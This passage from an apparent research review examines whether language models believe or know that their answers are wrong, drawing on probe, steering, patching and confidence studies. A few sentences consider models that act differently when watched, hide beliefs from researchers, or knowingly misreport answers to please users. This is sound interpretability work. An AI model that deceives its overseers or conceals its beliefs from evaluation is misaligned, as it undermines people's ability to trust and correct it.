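The strongest models' stated probabilities were a good guide to their other answers. A single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. This gives some reason to take the model's 95 percent seriously, but those probabilities were about patients, players and experiments. Models' stated confidence in their own answers has done much worse in some tests, such as Goel and colleagues', where it took only two values.

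Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to a model or to one run of it. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. By this measure, two runs with identical weights can hold different beliefs. If one run writes the false step and another finds the counterexample n = 6, the counterexample doesn't show that the first run believed its step was false.

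These results show that it can be useful to describe a model as having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the model believes anything. They also leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

### Why probes need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods can't identify beliefs by themselves, because other states could pass the same tests. Their main example is acceptance, a state in which someone treats a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A mathematician exploring a conjecture may assume it and derive its consequences. Her assumption has to be fairly consistent, can occur in any branch of mathematics and guides what she writes, so it does well on coherence, uniformity and use.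 A model that continues from "12 divides n" might be in a similar state.

Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay mostly the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To test for the difference, we could show the model the counterexample n = 6, or make an error more serious, and see whether it still relied on the step. Friedman and Duede add that some philosophers think beliefs themselves are fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones. If so, a probe used on one kind of prompt would find at most one fragment.

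Friedman and Duede compare the usual research on probes to studying an ostrich feather. They draw on a neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues, who argue that nobody could discover flight from an isolated feather. Biologists first observed birds flying, then asked what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede would similarly have researchers start with how a model's behavior changes with its instructions, tools, questions and earlier conversation.

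Most of this criticism applies more to the experiments done so far than to probes themselves. Researchers could vary the evidence and the stakes while recording both the probe's score and the model's behaviour. Friedman and Duede don't rule this out, though they say designing suitable data would be a research task in itself. They also mention that behaviour can be poor evidence. A model's reports about what it is doing are often misleading, and a model might act differently when it detects that someone is watching. If it hid a belief in every situation researchers could set up, only internal evidence could reveal it.

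### Whether a score is a degree of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who report that a model is 95 percent confident usually mean it literally, as a claim about the model's credence. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models do have credences, researchers' claims about them could be generally false, because the methods used to measure credences may not track them.

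Researchers commonly use three methods to estimate a language model's credence, or degree of confidence, in a statement. They can use the confidence the model states, or the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the statement is true. They can also ask a question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 attempts, we infer a credence of about 95 percent in that answer. If it names him 40 times and other directors 60 times, we infer about 40 percent.

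The methods can disagree. A model might state 95 percent confidence in the line about n, write that line in only 6 of 10 fresh attempts, and give "True" a probability of 0.8. The result of counting answers also depends on the temperature setting, which changes how often each answer appears without giving the model new information about divisibility by 12. And stated confidence can be well calibrated for the wrong reason. Keeling and Street quote Lin and colleagues' remark that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person.

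Smolin and Wilder's results, published two years later, address part of this worry. They treat each answer as an imperfect measurement of the same quantity, so no single method has to be right. For capable models on their tasks, these measurements agree well. The agreement doesn't show that z is a credence in the full psychological sense, but it would be hard to explain if each question produced an unrelated number.

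A probe's score has a further problem, because it partly reflects the researcher's data. Suppose researchers train the probe on equal numbers of right and wrong steps, and it gives our step a 0.9 probability of being wrong, which is odds of 9 to 1. They then retrain it on data in which only 10 percent of the steps are wrong but which are otherwise similar. The odds of an error in the training data fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 9, so the probe should now divide its odds by 9:

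9/1 × 1/9 = 1, a probability of 0.5.

The model and its hidden state have not changed, so neither 0.9 nor 0.5 can simply be the model's credence that the step is wrong. At most, the probe's ranking of steps could match the order of the model's credences, and researchers would need evidence from the model's behaviour to work out which credence each score corresponds to.

### When the signal and the assertion conflict

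Goldstein and Levinstein think that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, and find good evidence that language models meet all of them. Some are much easier to meet than others. Carrying information is one of the easier conditions, since a correctness signal carries information about errors in the same sense that smoke carries information about fire.

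A stricter condition comes from theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. A toad has perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies, so on these theories they represent such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights in a similar way. By this standard, a correctness signal represents "this is wrong" only if training favoured it because it tracked wrongness. A record of the problem's length could predict errors just as well, but training would have favoured it for another reason.

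Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, often make explicit plans and revise them when something fails, and beliefs and goals are a natural explanation for this. But users set the goals, each session usually starts afresh, and several stages of training encourage conflicting behaviour. They regard instability as potentially the most serious objection, since a small change in a question can greatly change what a model does.

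So the case of a model that states 95 percent while its probe gives 0.9 for an error is incomplete. We also need to know what else the model does:

| What else we observe | Judged by the four criteria | Judged by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the signal changes nothing, and the model builds on the step whatever the stakes | The signal fails on use, so it isn't a belief | The model believes the step |
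| The model avoids the step when errors are costly but asserts it to a reader who won't check, and editing the signal changes this | The signal is a good candidate for a belief that the step is false | The model believes the step is false and wants something other than a valid proof |
| Editing the signal changes how the model grades the step, but it builds on the step anyway | The signal passes on use only in part | The model mostly acts as if the step were true, so it believes or accepts it |
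| The model treats the step as true or false depending on small changes of wording | The signal is a poor candidate if it changes too | No single belief explains what the model does |

The two approaches conflict most in the third case. Someone who looks for internal representations could say that the model believes the step is false but that something else overrides this belief. An interpretationist would reply that a state that never determines what the model does in practice isn't its belief. It is similarly unclear what a person believes about a ladder if they call it unsafe whenever asked but climb it every day without hesitation.

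Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend the view that the model has beliefs in the fourth case. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the model could believe the step in one conversation and reject it in another without misreporting anything in either. The second is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe, which would make its instability evidence of lying. But if we count every inconsistency as a lie, no behaviour could show that a model is merely confused. The claim that the model is lying therefore needs independent evidence, such as its answers moving towards what each user seems to want to hear.

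When the probe and the model's assertion conflict, there may also be no true answer to the question of what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, without pursuing it, the view that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. Even then, we could describe the case completely by saying what the signal predicts, what editing it changes and how the model acts. That description would tell us most of what we need in practice, such as whether to trust the proof.

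### From belief to knowledge

Knowledge requires more than belief. A person can know something only if it is true, and most philosophers add that the person must believe it and not be right merely by luck. The traditional definition is justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which people have a justified true belief and still don't seem to know. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right, for instance, has a true belief about the time and good reason to trust a clock, but doesn't know what time it is.

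A model could be right about its error in the same lucky way. Suppose its hidden state at the false line about n functions as a belief that the step is wrong, but the state appears whenever a divisibility argument involves a number that isn't prime. The belief is true for 12, but it would be just as strong for "since 30 divides n², 30 divides n", which is correct because 30 is the product of three different primes. We can test for this by changing only the number. If the state marks the step as wrong for 12 and 18 and as right for 30 and 42, and keeps doing so for many other numbers, it is responding to something very close to whether the step is valid.

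Reliability matters too. In the earlier example of 1,000 proof steps, at least half of the probe's flags were false. Even if each flag were one of the model's beliefs, we wouldn't normally call even the correct ones knowledge, because beliefs of that kind would be wrong so often.

Some philosophers hold that people can know things without believing them. Their standard example is a nervous examinee who thinks he is guessing but keeps giving the correct dates, which he learned years ago. This example doesn't help much with the false proof step, because we credit the examinee with knowledge on the basis of his correct answers, whereas the model's assertion is wrong.

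Finally, a model can know enough to discover an error without knowing that it has made one. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish representations stored in a model's weights from those that appear in its activations as it responds to a prompt. The weights may store everything the model needs to work out that 12 divides 36 but not 6. If the model never puts these facts together while writing the proof, it misses the counterexample n = 6. It may give the right answer when someone asks about that case, but this shows only that it could have found the mistake. To show that the model knew the step was wrong when writing it, we need evidence that it had already drawn that conclusion.

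## Whether the correctness signal affects what the model says

A probe has its own weights, so it can use information in a hidden state that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state consists of just two numbers, a and b, and the model's confidence in its latest step is 3a. The second number, b, is high whenever the step is false. A probe that reads b detects every false step, but we could set b to any value without changing the model's confidence. By the criterion of use, b would therefore not be part of a belief that the step is false.

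Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, which can affect the computation at many later layers and tokens, so we can't tell whether a model uses a signal just by inspecting them. Researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's output changes.

### A right answer that never comes out

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), Karim, Sheaib and colleagues studied a simple case of unused information. Their prompts set KEY1 to "apple", add filler, set KEY2 to "banana", add more filler, and then ask for KEY1. The answer is one of about 50 words, so random guessing would be right about 2 percent of the time.

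With 256 tokens of filler in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20 percent of the time. In 64 percent of its errors, it gave another of the 50 words. On those errors, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right word 73.9 percent of the time, the best of four results. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right word 39 percent of the time. In a harder task, where one key receives three values in turn and the question asks for the first, the corresponding figures were 35 and 12 percent.

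Karim and colleagues compare the information about the right word in the hidden state with the information that reaches the model's choice. If all M words are equally likely to be right and the error rate is ε, a choice carries at least

log M − H(ε) − ε log(M − 1), where H(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε).

The model's preferred word among the 50 was right 25.5 percent of the time, which gives 0.45. The probe's accuracy gives 2.32, and certainty would give 3.91. The comparison is rough because the probe's accuracy covers only errors.

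The output layer uses the same final state as the probe, so the right word was still available at the last step, but another word scored higher. A bias towards recent words could explain many of these errors without any motive to misreport. In a version with 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the right pairing every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. But the probe recovers the word "apple" without showing that the model judged "banana" to be wrong, because a hidden state could contain the right word without anything that compares it with the model's answer.

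### What an intervention should change

Besides steering, researchers use activation patching, which copies hidden states, or parts of them, from one run to another. They might run a model on a prompt it answers correctly and on a similar one it gets wrong. They then copy the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second and let the second continue. If the answer improves, something in those activations affects the answer at that layer and token. Karim and colleagues used patching to trace the fault to the late layers, where attention tended to restore the right word and the small neural networks tended to spoil it.

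Both methods need an outcome to measure. A student who notices that 12 need not divide n will probably cross out the line or become less sure of her proof. Noticing the error doesn't give her the correct argument about 2 and 3, and forgetting it wouldn't improve her proof. So if a correctness signal works like a belief that the step is wrong, changing it should affect the model's stated confidence and how often it retracts the step, but the effect on the number of correct proofs could be small.

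### Four attempts to repair the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues counted the correct answers. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not influence it.

They had first found a large difference between the probe and the model's stated confidence. On Qwen2.5-3B, where the probe had its AUROC of 0.95, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. These ratings did help somewhat to tell wrong traces from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.67. In one example, the model has to calculate how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly gets 260 litres a day, but multiplies by 30 instead of 7 and rates its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gives a 0.932 probability that the answer is wrong.

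Yuan and colleagues also say that the first step alone, where the probe beat the word counter by 0.79 to 0.59, captures 98 percent of the performance on the full trace. That percentage compares the first step's 0.787 with 0.800, the full-trace score from a test on 89 cases. The first step's score is much lower than the 0.95 they report elsewhere.

They then tried four ways to use the signal to improve accuracy:

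| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer against the probe's direction, at five strengths | 53% before, 47 to 56% after | 60% before, 60 to 64% after |
| Choose one of 12 traces | 56% at random, 62% by probe, 75% by majority vote | 72% at random, 70% by probe, 75% by majority vote |
| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% before, 57% after | 70% before, 67% after |
| Blend in hidden states from a correct trace, in equal parts | 65% before, 0% after | 33% before, 7% after |

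Using the probe to choose among finished traces tests whether it can rank attempts at the same problem. Across both models and groups of 3, 8 and 12 traces, the probe's choices were right only about 1.5 percentage points more often than random ones. This test can't show whether the model uses the signal, because choosing among finished traces leaves the model unchanged.

A separate test suggests why. Yuan and colleagues had four models attempt 50 problems five times each, and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The average difference, d, was 0.55 standard deviations for the 3B model but only 0.13 for the 14B model. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, we can convert this into an AUROC within a problem:

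AUROC = Φ(d / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x.

This gives 0.65 for the 3B model and 0.54 for the 14B model. For a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, d was −0.30, so the probe rated wrong attempts slightly less likely to be wrong than correct ones. With only 14 problems, that result is compatible with no difference. Much of the 0.95 may therefore come from detecting hard problems, which doesn't help choose among attempts at the same problem.

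Asking a model to revise its answers doesn't test the signal either. When Yuan and colleagues asked models to revise only their wrong answers, accuracy rose by just 1 percentage point. The models usually couldn't fix their solutions, so even a perfect probe for choosing which answers to revise would have barely raised accuracy.

The patching did so much damage that its results are weak evidence about the error direction. A hidden state from another trace also contains that trace's numbers, wording and position in the argument. Replacing the hidden state completely left the 3B model with 35 percent accuracy, while blending the two states equally left it with 0 percent, which suggests that the mixing itself was harmful. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted only the error direction in the same experiment, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33 to 47 percent, the largest gain from any of their interventions.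 These rates match 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15, so the gain could easily be chance, but it hardly shows that the direction has no effect.

Yuan and colleagues also steered the model, but they do not report testing whether this changed its confidence, although its misplaced confidence was the original puzzle. The steering may also have a technical fault. Before fitting the probe, they divided each number in the hidden state by its standard deviation sᵢ, so on the original scale the probe's weights are wᵢ / sᵢ. The simplified code in their appendix applies wᵢ directly to the original hidden state. If their full code does the same, they steered along a different direction from the one the probe reads.

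So their experiments support the conclusion that these interventions don't reliably make the models reason better, which is a narrower claim than "not causal". *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* describes the steering result with similar caution.

### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

Even with the right scale, a probe's weights may be a poor choice for steering. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is an error signal plus an effect of the topic, and the second is the topic effect alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But right and wrong steps differ on average only in the first number, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0).

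If the model's later layers read the error only from the first number, a push of length 1 along (1, 0) has its full effect. A push of the same length along the probe's direction moves the first number by only 0.71, and it also moves the second number by 0.71, which may disturb how the model represents the topic. (If the model did the same subtraction as the probe, the probe's direction would be the better lever.)

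Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1.

Here Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w corrects strongly for that variation, as the subtraction does in the example. As λ grows, w approaches Δμ.

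They tested three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the best probe for true answers moved the margin between the true answer and the best false one 21 to 64 percent as much as Δμ did. For the sentiment of reviews, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ. Across layers, models and both concepts, the best steering direction matched the best probing direction or lay further toward Δμ in 59 of 60 cases.

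Yuan and colleagues may therefore have used a weak intervention. But Sadeghi and Becker did not test probes fitted the way Yuan and colleagues fitted theirs, and even a weak intervention should have some effect.

Even a better way of intervening on the model may not improve its reasoning. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to play a game in which it has to reach a target by combining six given numbers. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. The model writes "BACK" when it abandons a line of search. The game is simple enough for the researchers to determine exactly whether the target can still be reached at each step.

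By the end of a trace, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with three kinds of direction: probe weights, differences between averages, and vectors optimized to make correct final answers more likely. None of them helped consistently. When they steered attention heads on 256 test problems, one of the best results corrected 5 answers and spoiled 3. More frequent steering mainly spoiled more answers. It also changed the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, so the directions affected the model's behavior without improving its search.

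This is better evidence than Yuan and colleagues' that a signal can predict a model's success without helping it succeed, though it comes from only one tiny model. It doesn't show whether an error signal affects what a model says about its answer.

### Taking an answer back

Yang and Jia's *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* tests whether models take back wrong answers without being prompted. They asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected the wrong answers. In a separate conversation, they asked each model questions that checked its answer, such as where Hillary Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to recognize the error. Then they put the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

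Llama-3.1-8B usually didn't retract its wrong answers. It retracted 26 percent of them on these questions and 15 percent on questions about the children of named people. Two other models of about the same size retracted between 1.5 and 13 percent. The larger Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53 percent on the first kind of question.

Yang and Jia also trained probes on right and wrong answers to other questions, using GPT-4-turbo to write the wrong ones. On the models' own answers, these probes predicted retraction better than they predicted correctness.

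For steering, they used the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers in this other data. They added or subtracted it only at the last token of the model's answer, in several layers. Pushing towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70 percent of all answers, and pushing towards "right" brought retractions close to zero. For Llama-3.1-8B on the first kind of question, the rates were as follows. (The rates for right answers follow from the published precision, since half the answers were right.)

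| | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26% | 3% |
| Towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Towards "right" | 1% | 0% |

Steering has part of its effect by making the model keep writing. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after its answer 74 percent of the time. When steered towards "wrong", it almost never stopped there, and it often added details, such as a birthplace, that exposed the error. Adding the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue, raised its retraction of wrong answers from 26 to 57 percent. But adding "is" had no such effect on the questions about children, and steering still made a large difference after the word was added.

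In attention, the weights determine how much each earlier token counts, and value vectors carry the information from those tokens. Yang and Jia patched each separately, copying it from a steered run into an unsteered one with "is" added, and this did not destroy the text. Llama retracted 59 percent of wrong answers with the copied weights, about as many as before, and 98 percent with the copied value vectors. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing the information about the answer that later tokens receive.

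They tried the same direction on 188 school mathematics problems that Llama had got wrong. In one, Carla is downloading a file when a restart interrupts the download after 40 percent, and it has to begin again. The model wrote that 60 percent of the file remained. When pushed towards "wrong" at that point, it added that Carla "has to restart the download from the beginning" and got the right answer. Pushing towards "wrong" corrected 37.8 percent of the solutions overall, but pushing towards "right" at the same points also corrected 17.6 percent, so some of the gain probably came from simply disturbing the solution.

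Yang and Jia's steering was almost the reverse of Yuan and colleagues'. Yuan and colleagues subtracted an error signal from the whole solution to try to improve the reasoning, while Yang and Jia added one where a mistake occurred, which gave the model a cue to reconsider. If the signal works like recognition of an error, adding it at a mistake should help more than removing it. However, the mathematics test included only wrong solutions, and adding the signal might have spoiled correct ones.

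| | Yuan and colleagues | Yang and Jia |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Mathematics in several steps | Short factual answers |
| Direction | Weights of a probe trained on the model's own traces | Difference between average states for right and wrong answers to other questions |
| Change | Remove or reverse the sign of error while the model reasons | Add a sign of "wrong" or "right" at the end of the answer |
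| Outcome | Whether the final answer is right | Whether the model retracts its answer |
| Result | Accuracy changes by −6 to +4 points | Retraction rises above 70 percent or falls close to zero |

The two results are compatible, because a signal could strongly affect whether a model keeps its answer without helping it find a better one. The results may also concern different signals, since neither group tested the other's direction.

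### Whether the direction deserves the name "belief"

Yang and Jia conclude that a model retracts an answer only if it believes at the time that the answer is wrong, and that when it stands by an error, it believes the answer is right, even though its weights store facts that contradict the answer. If so, the model usually isn't knowingly misreporting when it makes these errors. The effect of adding "is" fits this reading, because once the model writes down a birthplace, the relevant fact is in its context.

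Calling the direction "belief" assumes part of the conclusion. Yang and Jia found the direction by comparing right answers with wrong ones. On the models' own answers, it tracked retraction better than it tracked correctness, and they take this as a sign that it measures what the model believes. The direction could also represent how plausible an answer sounds, or whether the model is ready to stop writing. In either case, pushing the model's activations along it could produce the same retractions. Someone who thinks the model knows its answer is wrong could say that its answers in the separate conversation express its belief, and that the direction only controls its willingness to correct itself.

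There is some support for calling the direction "belief". The data used to find it contained no retractions, yet it predicts and controls them on other questions. It also captures more than uncertainty in the model's output, since three measures of that uncertainty predicted Llama's retractions hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53. A further test would push the model towards "wrong" and ask something that depends on the answer, such as whether Clinton belongs on a list of politicians from Chicago. If the push changed only whether the model retracted its answer, "belief" would be too strong a word.

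Yang and Jia's steering may also have been much stronger than the natural difference between a right and a wrong answer. They added that difference, multiplied by 1.2, at each of nine layers of Llama, and the hidden state carries each addition forward. The steering therefore shows that the model can respond to the direction. The evidence that the direction matters at its normal strength is only correlational, because it comes from the probe's predictions without steering.

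A similar circularity affects the strongest steering result on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. Steering from low to high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5 to 7.0 percent. But the researchers had built the direction from cases with a high or low value of

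m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining).

A direction that separates these cases partly represents the choice to abstain, so we would expect it to change abstention. The researchers attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers. This shift is hard to separate from whether the model abstains, because it abstains whenever abstaining has the highest probability.

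*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) avoids some of this problem. It takes a direction for Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence and removes the part shared with a direction for the model's answer probabilities. Steering towards low confidence along what remained still made the model abstain more often. The model's stated confidence and its willingness to answer therefore seem to share an internal cause, although the title suggests that this cause reflects commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

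### Doubt that doesn't pick out the errors

Steering Llama towards "wrong" made it retract 87 percent of its right answers, so its retractions no longer showed which answers were wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes the same problem when a user objects to an answer. Steering Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answers stopped it from abandoning right ones, which it had done in 6.1 percent of cases. But the model also corrected wrong answers less often, in 1.5 percent of cases instead of 13.8 percent, and its accuracy stayed the same.

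One remedy is to let a probe decide when to steer. Steering guided by probes that predicted whether the first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gains would have been 6.9 and 1.5 points. So at least for the smaller model, steering could have raised accuracy much more with a better signal for when to use it.

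Confident errors may also be harder to influence. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions and counted how many wrong answers became "I don't know". They called an error uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it repeated it in at least four. Both groups include only questions that the model did not answer correctly in any attempt.

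| Increase in abstention, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

This fits the unreliable uncertainty explanation for the uncertain errors, where a little steering was often enough to make the model say that it didn't know. It offers little support for the idea that the model has a similar hidden doubt when it makes confident errors. But Sadeghi and Becker started steering at the end of the question, before there was an answer to judge, and most of the "unknown" examples used to find their direction were questions on which the model had already abstained. So their result doesn't rule out a sign of error that appears only after the model has answered.

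For the false step about n, the most informative test might be to subtract the signal at its natural strength. We could do this at the end of "since 12 divides n², 12 divides n" and at the end of the true version with 7 in place of 12, then ask the model how sure it is of each. If its confidence rose only for the false sentence, the signal had been lowering it, but not enough to stop the model from saying 95 percent. As a control, we would have to subtract a random component of the same size. If confidence didn't change, the signal might still affect something else, such as whether the model checks the step.

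## Whether the signal is the model's judgement of its own answer

A correctness signal could indicate that a step is false without indicating that the model itself made the mistake, even if the signal lowers the model's confidence. Similarly, a teacher could find a false step in an old, unsigned proof without judging that she made a mistake, because she doesn't recognize the proof as her own.

For the line "since 12 divides n², 12 divides n", the signal might represent "this sentence is false", which is a claim about numbers, or "the speaker I am voicing would call this false", which is a claim about a character. It might also represent "my answer is wrong". This last representation is second-order because it is about the model's own judgement, whereas representations of the world are first-order. A model knows in the full sense that it is wrong only if it has this second-order representation.

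Suppose a model can tell that the line is false. Each kind of signal should then appear in different situations:

| What the signal means | The model writes the line as an assistant | The model marks the line in a student's work | The model plays a student who believes the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" | Present | Present | Present |
| "The speaker I am voicing would call this false" | Present | Present | Absent |
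| "My answer is wrong" | Present | Absent | Absent, unless the model treats the student's lines as its own answers |

Most probe experiments cover only one of these situations, so they can't tell the three meanings apart.

### A verdict that forms after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues based their study of Gemma's trivia answers on a theory from neuroscience about how people notice their own errors. On a first-order account of confidence, the signal that selects an answer also sets the confidence in it. In a language model, this signal would be the probability of the answer's tokens. If three answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, even the most probable one is more likely to be wrong than right, so this signal can indicate an error, although Kumaran and colleagues argue that it never could in a model that always picks the most probable answer. On the second-order account, a partly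 separate process evaluates the finished answer. This account can be tested, because it predicts that the model's verdict should depend on information that the token probabilities lack.

Gemma 3 27B first answered 7,227 questions and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, the researchers showed the model each question and the answer it had given, followed by a line break, and asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N). They then asked for a second answer. They read the hidden state at the line break, which they call PANL ("post-answer newline"). This state can reflect the question and the answer but not the request to check, because the request comes later.

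They trained a linear probe on this state to predict whether Gemma would say Y or N. The AUROCs were:

| Predictor of Gemma's verdict | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both together (for all answers, also whether the answer was right) | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Hidden state at the line break | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Among wrong answers, the token probabilities hardly predict which ones Gemma will reject. This is good evidence that Gemma evaluates its answers separately, rather than just rejecting those it gave a low probability. A classifier that used the words and lengths of the question and answer reached only 0.56 at predicting these rejections. The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe reached 0.92 on wrong answers, and for Gemma on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence supports, contradicts or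 is neutral towards another. On the neutral cases, stated confidence was almost useless for predicting the verdict (0.53), but a probe on the hidden state reached 0.87.

These figures don't show that the model knows about errors it doesn't report. The probe was trained on Gemma's verdicts rather than on the correct answers, and its score correlated at 0.91 with the answer margin but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. For most of the wrong answers that Gemma approved, its internal state at the line break already resembled approval. In these cases the internal evaluation and the stated verdict agree, as they would if the model had made an honest mistake.

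When the researchers asked for a second answer, however, Gemma changed 27 percent of the wrong answers it had just approved. The state at the line break predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the model's outputs. Gemma therefore approved some answers despite a doubt that affected what it did next, which fits unreliable uncertainty.

The hidden state also contained some information about which errors Gemma could fix. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. The probe predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.61, while Gemma's outputs predicted them no better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues consider this a sign that the evaluation has access to the model's knowledge. The effect is modest, but the probe still helped predict successes after they controlled for question difficulty, measured by how often Gemma got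 each question right in 20 fresh attempts.

### What the interventions add

To test whether Gemma uses this state, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input representations of the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the information about which answer the model was checking. Its discrimination between right and wrong answers fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means none. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer. Restoring it at the line break at layer 30 brought discrimination back to 0.89. Restoring it at either of two later tokens had no effect, although probes could also read the verdict at those tokens.

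Averaging out the state at the line break did no harm by itself, but averaging out the last token of the answer as well did. At layer 27, discrimination was 0.82 with only the answer token averaged out and 0.31 with both. The line break therefore seems to hold a copy of the evaluation that is enough to support the verdict but isn't needed if the copy at the answer token is intact.

A restored state might bring back the answer itself rather than a judgement of it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for stated confidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by moving the state at the line break from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the model's stated confidence in a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised its stated confidence in a low-confidence answer, although the text stayed the same. Swaps between answers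 with similar confidence had no such effect. The state therefore carries something like a level of confidence that transfers between answers.

### Whether asking creates the assessment

If a model evaluates its answer only when asked to, it should need to attend to the question and answer while producing a confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues blocked this attention in their confidence study, and only about 10 percent of Gemma's ratings changed, no more than when they blocked attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention to the line break changed about 21 percent of ratings with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

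For short answers, the request mostly seems to retrieve an assessment that the model has already made. The researchers call this the main route but not the only one, which is sensible because the block left four fifths of the ratings intact. They also found the pattern on mathematics problems and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, where they examined only the final answer, not the steps leading to it.

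However, the assessment forms only as the model finishes its answer. When the researchers altered the hidden state just before the answer began, the model's stated confidence did not change. So a model could write something false and judge it false only a token later. Such a model would not have known its answer was false as it wrote it, though it could still be misreporting if it stood by the answer afterwards.

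We don't know whether the same happens at the end of a proof step. To test this, we could record the hidden state at the end of the line about n while the model writes its proof, without telling it that a check will follow. If that state predicted the verdict the model gave when asked later better than the state just before the line did, the request for a verdict wouldn't have created the assessment.

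### The answer or its author

Kumaran and colleagues define a second-order signal as one from a partly separate process that evaluates the answer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter condition, requiring a representation about the model's own representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". A process that checks whether an answer fits a question, no matter who gave the answer, would satisfy Kumaran and colleagues' definition but not the stricter condition.

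The signal at the line break may well be impersonal in this way. In the foil test, the prompt called the answer "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer". A probe trained on Gemma's own answers still predicted Gemma's verdicts on clearly wrong foils with an AUROC of 0.84.

The foil test also included Gemma's own answers, apparently under the same impersonal label. Gemma approved 59 percent of its own wrong answers, compared with 31 percent of the most plausible foils. In the main experiment, which used the label "your answer", it approved 68 percent of its own wrong answers. This comparison comes close to changing only the label, but the 59 percent comes from a subset of the questions, so we can't attribute the 9-point difference to the label. Most of Gemma's leniency remained when the prompt didn't identify the answers as its own, probably because its own errors are the ones it finds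 most plausible.

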